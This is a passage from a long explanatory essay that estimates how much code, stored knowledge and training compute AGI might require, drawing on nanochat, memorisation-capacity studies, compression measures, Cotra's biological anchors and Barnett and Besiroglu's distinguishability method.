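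No program can compute these quantities in general, because they are all defined in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore published a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, so that people and machines would start with roughly the same priors.

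## How much information current AI systems contain

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Turing could only guess the size of the machine he wanted, but we can measure the parts of a language model separately. The code defines and trains the network, the training data supply the text, and the weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. These roughly correspond to Turing's child program, its education and what it retains. The training text of a large model can be a hundred million times as long as the code of a small one, so a claim about "the information in an AI system" means little unless it specifies which part.

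### Eight thousand lines of code

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a minimal public program for making a chatbot. It has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, which train a model, run it and display a chat page (Willison 2025). According to the documentation of *nanochat*, the files total about 330 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits. Running the program for four hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. A twelve-hour run produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

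A bigger model need not have a longer program. In a later version of *nanochat*, a single setting, the number of layers, controls the size of the model. Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT trains medium-sized models with about 600 lines of code (Willison, 2023). Nielsen doubted that anyone would find an intelligent program as short as a thousand lines. nanoGPT shows that a few hundred lines can train a model that writes fluent English, but a model at the level of GPT-2 doesn't refute him.

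The 330 kilobytes exclude PyTorch, the large library that the program uses to multiply matrices and work out how to adjust the weights. They also exclude the compilers, operating system and chips designed for this arithmetic that PyTorch needs, and the work other people did to collect and filter the training text. Under the invariance theorem, all this software belongs to the interpreter, and a complete description must include whatever part of it nanochat uses. That part is surely much shorter than PyTorch as a whole, which supports thousands of other programs and contains a lot of code meant to make it run faster. The length of the code also doesn't measure the decades of research spent finding those 8,000 lines.

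John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video game Doom, has made a similar claim about AGI itself. In an interview transcribed by transcript.lol, he said the code would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", and that one person could conceivably write it. At nanochat's average of 41 bytes a line, 10,000 to 100,000 lines come to between 3 and 33 million bits. Carmack based his line count on a general impression of what people knew about brains and AI, and did not derive it. The nanochat code partly supports him by showing that a program for learning from text can be short, but it doesn't show how much code it would take to add whatever such programs still lack. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) reports that Carmack was by then teaching a robot to play a real Atari console with a camera and a joystick, to work on fundamental problems that he considered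 unsolved.

### Bits per parameter

The weights are far longer than the code, but their file size is a poor measure of how much information they contain. A network's file is as large before training as after, even though a short program and a random seed can reproduce all the untrained weights. File size also depends on the format. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the file with little effect on the model. Ordinary compression software doesn't remove this excess. For example, gzip reduced the weights of one small network only to 92 per cent of their original size. Researchers have therefore measured what models can reproduce, using data whose information content they know exactly.

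Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. A program gave each one a name, a pronoun, and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. (The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked.) Apart from the name, each person therefore takes

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits,

where the factors are the numbers of possible dates, cities, universities, subjects, employers and pronouns. The program turned these facts into short English biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on nothing else. From the accuracy of each model they calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

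Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions about the facts, so they had not merely learned to recite the biographies. Junk text reduced capacity more than any change of design. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk, though marking the useful passages with a special token raised this to half. A model trained on the open web may therefore store well under 2 bits per parameter.

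Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no meaning or patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token took 11 bits and each sequence 704. The researchers calculated how many bits a model had memorised by taking the information in the data and subtracting the bits still needed to specify the data with the help of the model's predictions. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off, at 25.1 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. The average over all model sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits used to store each weight increased capacity by only 9 per cent.

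The higher figure counts any improvement in predicting random tokens, while the lower one counts only facts about named people. Neither figure is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test, where a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had to memorise random labels. Morris and colleagues point out that training may miss the best possible weights, so such experiments give only a lower bound on how much a network can hold.

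For example, the smaller version of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and takes up 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. It can store 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, which is 6 to 11 per cent of the file size.

The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues put this text at about 7 terabytes, but that is fewer than four bits per token, too few for uncompressed text. At the more usual two or three bytes per token, the text takes up 30 to 45 terabytes, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. Even at the higher capacity, the model can store only one bit per 500 tokens, so it must have discarded nearly all of the text.

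The remainder can still be a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words and believe they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. That is plausible only if the wording itself is not counted as knowledge and textbooks repeat one another a great deal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the undisclosed sizes of companies' models, cites a much less favourable calculation, in which memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

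A model's capacity also differs from what it contains. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, the models retained less about each passage and predicted new text better. A model can multiply without storing every product, but the procedure for multiplying may take few bits or many, and experiments with random data cannot measure how many.

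### Compression with the model's own weight included

Data compression provides a broader measure, because any program that predicts text can also compress it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the method, called arithmetic coding, on the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, the coder keeps a part of the interval 0.45 wide. If the model then gives I a probability of 0.6, the coder keeps 0.6 of that part, which is 0.27 wide. After the last letter, any number inside the remaining interval identifies the whole string. If the model gives a text probability P, the compressed text takes about −log₂ P bits, and training a language model minimises this quantity.

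Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip. Although trained mainly on text, it also compressed pieces of photographs better than PNG, an image format, and recorded speech better than FLAC, an audio format. However, decoding the result requires the model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the weights included, the compressed Wikipedia data takes up 14,008 per cent of its original size. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters achieved 17.7 per cent, weights included.

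The measure would be worthless if it left out the size of the model, because a decoder that contained the whole of Wikipedia could reproduce it from a single bit. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) accepts that, strictly, the parameters should count. Their size becomes small relative to the text when the body of text is large enough. Compared with LZMA2, the best general-purpose compressor in the test, Chinchilla saves a further 14.7 per cent of the text's original size. If both rates held steady, those savings would equal the model's own 140 gigabytes after about 950 gigabytes of text. Compression keeps improving as models get larger, but by less and less, according to a curve that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) fitted to the compression rates of 80 models.

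Adding the full size of the weights file also counts any redundancy in it, which sequential coding (also called prequential coding) avoids. The sender and the receiver begin with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this with each new batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and a copy of the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights. For a model trained with nanochat, the message would consist of a 330-kilobyte program, the software it runs on and the encoded text.

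Most of that message specifies the text. To estimate the share that belongs to the network, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, subtract the bits that the same text would take with the final network:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

Zᵢ is the ith batch, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of prediction error against the number of training tokens, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the error fell in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the estimate would be half of 7 bits times a billion, or 3.5 billion bits, regardless of the number of parameters. On random data the error never falls, so the estimate is zero.

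The subtraction doesn't prove a bound, because both terms are upper bounds and the difference between them may be too small. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly repairs this by proving that the area bounds a description length of the weights, but that length doesn't count the information about which weights the training procedure tends to produce. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduces a stricter method, which trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates and counts only the bits needed to steer the student towards the teacher. It doesn't count the details of any particular text, and its estimates are usually several times smaller. They still include facts that the student learned early and later forgot.

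### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The Kolmogorov complexity of a trained network is the length of the shortest program that reproduces its weights, and it can be small even for a very capable network. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so a short program can reproduce AlphaZero's megabytes of weights by running the training again. By this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the measure ignores the thousands of hours of processor time that the training took.

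Finzi and colleagues therefore restrict the observer's computation. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to specify the data X with its help. They call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that such an observer can learn from the data, and the entropy is whatever still looks random to it. Encrypted text has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for anyone without the key, even if the original message was simple.

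They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the networks quickly learned to do this perfectly, so the data contained little of either quantity. The networks could not learn to predict rule 30's output, which was effectively random. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are eight bits long and take the same computation to run.

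The amount of structure also depends on how much computation the observer has. For rule 54, networks with a limited compute budget learned a growing collection of patterns and the results of their collisions. Above a certain budget, a network that could apply the same layers repeatedly did better by working through the steps one at a time, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. Legg's general predictors also save length by running longer, on a much larger scale. A language model's weights may take many bits to describe partly because the model has to answer quickly. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops like the one for rule 54 to be rare with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

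They also compared kinds of data, using equal computation for each. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. Small photographs had the lowest, because over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. In every case the structure was a tiny fraction of the total information, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much a system can learn from it. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task, and the estimates apply only to the kinds of network the researchers trained.

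None of these measurements gives a lower bound on the length of an AGI program. Finzi and colleagues put Chaitin's limit on provable complexity at a few thousand bits for typical machines, so no proof can rule out a short, extremely slow program that could replace the weights of the largest models.

### How much people remember

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used behavioural experiments, rather than anatomy, to estimate how much information human memory holds. People read text, looked at pictures or heard words, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect partial memories. They retained roughly two bits per second, whatever the material. Over seventy years of sixteen waking hours a day, that would come to about 2.9 billion bits. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated about a billion bits, the amount Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game.

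In a 1968 passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Marvin Minsky tried to classify what he knew and found fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand items each. He concluded that a machine needed about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might suffice for a very great intelligence. Carl Sagan later quoted him as saying that a million bits might be enough. Minsky didn't remember saying this and suspected that it came from the 1968 passage, where he had counted elements of knowledge rather than bits.

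By then, projects to write down common sense by hand, such as Cyc, had reached about a million entries without coming close to an ordinary person's knowledge, so he had raised his estimate of what a person might need to between 10 and 100 million. He assumed a few hundred bits per entry and put the total at a few hundred megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc. That is right for 10 million entries, but 100 million entries of 300 bits take 3.75 gigabytes.

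Freitas and Merkle also report estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, which assume that each connection between neurons stores about one bit. These are estimates of how much the brain's hardware might hold, while Landauer's billion bits is an estimate of how much a person can retrieve in a memory test. An AI model's file size exceeds its measured capacity in a similar way, but by a far smaller factor. Landauer's tests also missed skills such as walking or recognising a face, so his figure does not cover all the information in a mind.

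| What is measured | Bits |
|---|---|
| Code of *nanochat*, without libraries | 2.6 million |
| Code of an AGI, according to Carmack | 3 to 33 million |
| Human memory, according to Landauer | about 1 billion |
| Human knowledge, from Minsky's later count at 300 bits per unit | 3 to 30 billion |
| Capacity of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) at 2 or 3.6 bits each | 16 or 29 billion |
| File of the same model, at 32 bits per parameter | 256 billion |
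| Human brain, at one bit per connection | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Training text of the same model | 2.4 to 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |

By these figures, a small language model from 2024 could store more facts than a person remembers, yet it was far from matching people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Limited storage therefore probably does not explain why such models fell short.

### A small core with a library

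If most of a model's weights hold facts, engineers might move the facts to a searchable store and keep only a small network that reasons about them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes this design, in which the model works like a processor and outside stores hold most of the knowledge. The small network might then need far fewer bits than current models have, but only if reasoning can be separated from knowledge.

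Some experiments suggest that a model's memory for facts and its ability to reason are partly separable. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) tested models of different sizes on recalling facts and on answering questions about a passage they were given. Both abilities improved with size, but recall improved faster. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained networks that pass a text through the same layers several times. The repetition did not increase the number of facts stored per parameter, but it made the networks better at combining facts, so extra computation can improve reasoning without extra weights.

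Knowledge, by contrast, seems to need storage. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks that divide their weights among 32 "experts" and use only 8.8 per cent of all parameters at a time. These networks could store nearly as much knowledge as ordinary ones of the same total size. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models whose weights had been severely rounded could still write rare words that they could no longer define.

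This last result can support either side. Fluent language survived the loss of knowledge, as the small-core hypothesis predicts. But a model that uses a word it can't define probably wouldn't reason well, and looking up uncertain words would help only if the model could identify them, just as a doctor with a good library still has to know enough medicine to suspect the right disease. *AI Meets Brain* itself attributes logical reasoning to the knowledge inside the parameters, which suggests that a core could lose some of its ability along with its facts.

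A store also helps only if the model uses it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that an indexed set of files enlarges what a model can reason about, much as writing did for people. It warns that a model may skip the index and answer from its weights, in which case its old limits remain.

If the definition of AGI requires an adult's knowledge, moving facts into a store doesn't shorten the complete system. It reduces the difficulty more than the length, because people have already written down most of those facts. If the hypothesis is right, what researchers still have to find is much smaller than the weights of current models. The experiments with small models don't yet show how small it could be.

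## From amounts of information to amounts of computing power

Even if the core of an AGI turns out to be small, someone has to find its weights, which developers now do by training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ajeya Cotra estimated the training compute for advanced AI from biological quantities, including the size of the genome. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead started from the statistical difference between human-written and model-written text.

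### Six anchors

Cotra published her draft report in September 2020, while she worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She defined the model by its effects rather than its abilities, but *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, supposes that the model would need to be about as smart as a person.

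Cotra compared training such a model, using 2020 methods, to six biological "anchors". The central figures below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per training example | 10³² | 15 or 20% |
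| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the genome, and years of experience per example | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20 or 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Two weights appear twice because Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten report them in opposite order. Alexander gives figures of 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP for the three neural network anchors, which are lower than Epoch AI's. His formula is 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so his figures are the bottoms of the three ranges, while Epoch AI's are close to the middles.

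The lifetime figures differ for another reason. Alexander uses 10²⁴ operations, the total for a brain that performs 10¹⁵ per second for 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI gives 10²⁷ before Cotra's final adjustments and 10²⁸ after. Cotra thought the lower values implausible partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022 and did not transform the world, so Alexander's figure was too low for the methods of that time.

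### The genome anchor step by step

Cotra's calculation depends on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Someone playing a slot machine sees the result in a second, while a company founder may wait ten years. The rounded figures in Alexander's review are enough to reproduce her result.

1. Parameters. The genome takes up 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Each byte counts as one parameter, so N = 7.5 × 10⁸.
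2. Running cost. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Cotra allows ten times as much for a less efficient machine. The model therefore uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second.
3. Number of examples. Cotra's scaling rule makes the number of training examples grow as N^0.8. Alexander's figures for the neural network anchors imply 10¹⁴ examples for 10¹⁵ parameters, or about 100 × N^0.8. For the genome, that comes to 1.3 × 10⁹ examples.
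4. Length of each example. Evolution judges a genome only after an animal has lived with it, so Cotra assumes a horizon of years. Two and a half years is about 8 × 10⁷ seconds.

The product is

10¹⁶ × 8 × 10⁷ × 1.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

The size of the genome affects only the parameter count and has little effect on the total. If a tenth of the genome matters, the total falls by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six. Smith's estimate of 2.4 million bits for the whole body would lower the total to 2 × 10³⁰. But reducing the horizon from two and a half years to one second would divide it by 80 million. An estimate based on this anchor therefore depends mainly on a guess about feedback, which the genome doesn't supply.

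The anchor also assumes that engineers can improve a compact genome by gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Evolution worked without this calculation. Shuvaev and colleagues trained artificial genomes, but with help from networks already trained on the task. Copying evolution more directly would require growing each candidate genome into a brain and letting that brain gain experience before evaluating the genome.

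### From compute to dates, and Cotra's revision

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that developers would spend more each year, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output on a single training run. In her model, the probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

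Two years later Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probabilities to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her median moved to about 2040. The most important reason was that she now thought it enough for a model to automate most of the work in AI research, whereas she had earlier pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She also thought such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. Finally, she found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

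One revision pushed the forecast later. The research behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla had shown that, for the best use of compute, training data should grow in proportion to N rather than N^0.8. Cotra based the size of her networks on the brain, so they now needed more data and more compute. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that a more efficient way to train models should never lengthen a forecast, since developers could still use the old method. This is a fair criticism of fixing N in advance, because a developer wants a certain level of performance and may reach it with a smaller network trained on more data than a brain gets.

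### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations, rejects the whole approach. In one conversation, Yudkowsky argues with Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010 and that this would bring human-level AI. The hardware arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

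Yudkowsky says that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, on what people know about cognition and algorithms, and on how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but he had no measurement of the other two factors, and ignorance of either one would spoil the forecast. Alexander illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon.

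Yudkowsky also argued that a well-designed mind could run on fewer operations than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred steps in a row during a quick act of perception and has to compensate by working in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate slow parallel ones, but not the reverse. He added that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. The argument about serial steps is more relevant, because wasted energy doesn't imply wasted operations.

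Defenders of the report replied that Cotra wanted to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If training a very large model by known methods would work, a better idea could only bring AGI sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and held that we would still learn very little from such a bound about when AGI arrives. The bound also holds only if a network of the chosen size, trained in the chosen way, becomes intelligent. The evolution anchor is the most likely of the six to meet this condition, but it's so high that it hardly constrains a forecast.

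Cotra's weighted average also drew criticism. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his review of April 2020, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach. Alexander changed the weights and several economic assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. That stability was misleading, because the largest error was in an input that he changed too little.

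### Which inputs proved wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumed growth rates with the measured ones. Crox was assessing Tom Davidson's later version of the model, but most of his findings apply to Cotra's too. Both forecasters had expected effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

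Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. They made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Their forecast for algorithms was far too low, since they expected efficiency to rise by about 30 per cent a year and measured efficiency tripled each year.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task, and said she had spent less time on this input than on the others. Even the unadjusted rate is an efficiency gain of only 68 per cent a year. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

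An error in a growth rate compounds. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching 10³³ requires a 10¹⁰-fold increase. That takes 18 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than ten if it grows 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. Marius Hobbhahn had already moved the median to 2036 in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He had also warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and falling prices as fixed numbers.

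Alexander concludes that correcting one or two inputs would have made the report's forecast look prescient. But Crox's comparison tests only how fast computing power grew, not whether 10³³ FLOP, or any other anchor, is the amount AGI needs. A forecast of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but events haven't yet confirmed it.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) is harsher. It argues that multiplying five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically gives an answer within a factor of about five of the truth because some errors cancel, but only if the person guessing roughly understands each quantity. Averaging several anchors likewise helps only if the process that produced them was sound, and the post doubts that process because one anchor mostly counts computation by nematodes. The post also argues that test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each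 answer, is the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected. A commenter replied that gains from test-time compute soon cost more than hiring people and are small compared with the growth in training.

Alexander also says that the shortest horizon has been ruled out, because models already complete most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the amount of experience behind each training example, while his is the length of the tasks the finished model can do. If models that learned largely by predicting the next token can do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence for her short horizon. Her successors use task length instead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses it to set the effective compute for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, without any estimate from biology.

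### How long a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method that researchers could test before AGI exists. They began with the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that language models minimise in training. If people choose the next token with probabilities p and the model predicts it with probabilities q, the loss is

L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of human text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors. With natural logarithms, both are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

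The divergence determines how quickly an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, can identify the writer. The judge starts with even odds. Each token multiplies them by its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds rises by D per token on average, so the number of tokens needed is about

k ≈ ln(odds) / D.

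To reach odds of 20 to 1 at a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs ln 20 / 0.01 ≈ 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge because they miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing the evidence from each token by a constant "slowdown", so a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 15,000 tokens instead of 300. They propose measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it.

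### From divergence to compute

A scaling law connects the divergence to the resources used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

L(N, T) = E + A/N^α + B/T^β.

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6NT FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the constant E, which scaling does not reduce, as the entropy of human text. The other two terms are then the divergence, and one can look for the combination of N and T that makes them small enough with the least compute.

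The published fit has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These constants give the following results for odds of 20 to 1:

| Divergence (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens at a slowdown of 50 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (about Chinchilla's level) | 12 | 600 | 5 × 10²³ |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,500 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 300 | 15,000 | 6 × 10³² |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 2 × 10³⁹ |

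Fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. The third row also requires 2.6 × 10¹⁷ training tokens, about 17,000 times as many as were used to train Llama 3. The method assumes that suitable data exist in any quantity.

To estimate the compute for transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of Epoch's staff. They put the slowdown between about 10 and 289, and the length of text over which the model must pass between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens. At 90 per cent confidence, the middle of both ranges corresponds to roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The most favourable end of each range gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the least favourable gives 4 × 10⁴⁴. These estimates span about twenty orders of magnitude, similar to the spread for which Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's anchors.

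The result is also very sensitive to E. If the true entropy of human text is 0.05 nats lower than the fitted constant, even an infinitely large model would still have a divergence of 0.05 nats, and an ideal judge could tell its text from human text after about 60 tokens. The result therefore depends on the law holding far outside its tested range, to a precision that the fit may not have.

### An upper bound, if text is enough

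Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because copying people exactly is harder than doing their work. For example, a program can play Go very well in a style that no person would mistake for human. But a program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell from another grandmaster must be very good, because most games are shorter than that. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls the output a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it depends on the scaling law continuing. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting.

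The bound also assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from a person is at least as competent as that person. This is true by definition for anything people do in text if the copying is perfect, but if it is only approximate, it depends on where the remaining errors fall. Suppose people write 300-token proofs with one crucial step, which they always get right. A model copies everything else perfectly but gets that step right only 5 per cent of the time. Its divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats per proof, which is 0.01 nats per token. The formula therefore gives 300 tokens, as in the earlier example, even though the model fails 19 times in 20.

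An ideal judge reading the model's own proofs would usually detect the model at the first wrong step. The training loss doesn't reflect this because it measures how well the model predicts human text, and evidence can accumulate at a different rate in text the model writes.

Requiring a longer stretch of text helps. If an ideal judge needs 30,000 tokens, or a hundred proofs, the model is allowed only 0.03 nats per proof and must take the right step 97 per cent of the time. But if a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 30,000 tokens, the model is allowed 1.5 nats per proof and needs to take the right step only 22 per cent of the time. A real expert might look straight at the crucial step, and a constant slowdown would then describe the expert poorly.

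Turing's interrogator could also choose the questions, whereas the judge in this method reads ordinary samples. Failing badly in situations that arise once in a million tokens would barely raise a model's average loss, but an interrogator could search for those situations. Text also omits much of the work behind it. A biology paper reports an experiment but not all the thinking and failed attempts that led to it, so a model might write convincing papers without being able to plan the research. Indistinguishable text would therefore be enough for AGI only if it covered the full range of intellectual tasks, including rare ones, and the judge could examine its substance.

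### Compared with actual training runs

Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate its training compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu put the largest training run known in early 2023 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models, but few estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers seldom disclose the necessary numbers.

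If raw training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander reports, it would have risen from 10²⁵ in early 2023 to about 10²⁷ by autumn 2026. That rough estimate is more than seven orders of magnitude below the middle of Barnett and Besiroglu's ranges.

Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so it is fairer to compare them with effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, growth of 10.7-fold a year gives roughly 10²⁹ by 2026. That is above her lifetime anchor and about three orders of magnitude below the next one. If today's best systems are not AGI, the lifetime anchor was too low. If they are, as Huang and Brockman claim, the other five anchors overestimated the compute required for AGI, though they could still be correct as upper bounds.

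## Roadmaps that divide AGI into capabilities and milestones

Unlike an estimate of training compute, a roadmap is meant to show which abilities a trained system would still lack. It sets out a starting point, an end point, the capabilities or milestones in between, and a test for each. Many industries plan this way, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice mention the American semiconductor industry and Philips Medical Systems as successful examples in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*. But a chip maker knows what its factories produce today and what its next chips should do, whereas AGI researchers have disagreed about both the starting point and the end point.

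### The Knoxville workshop

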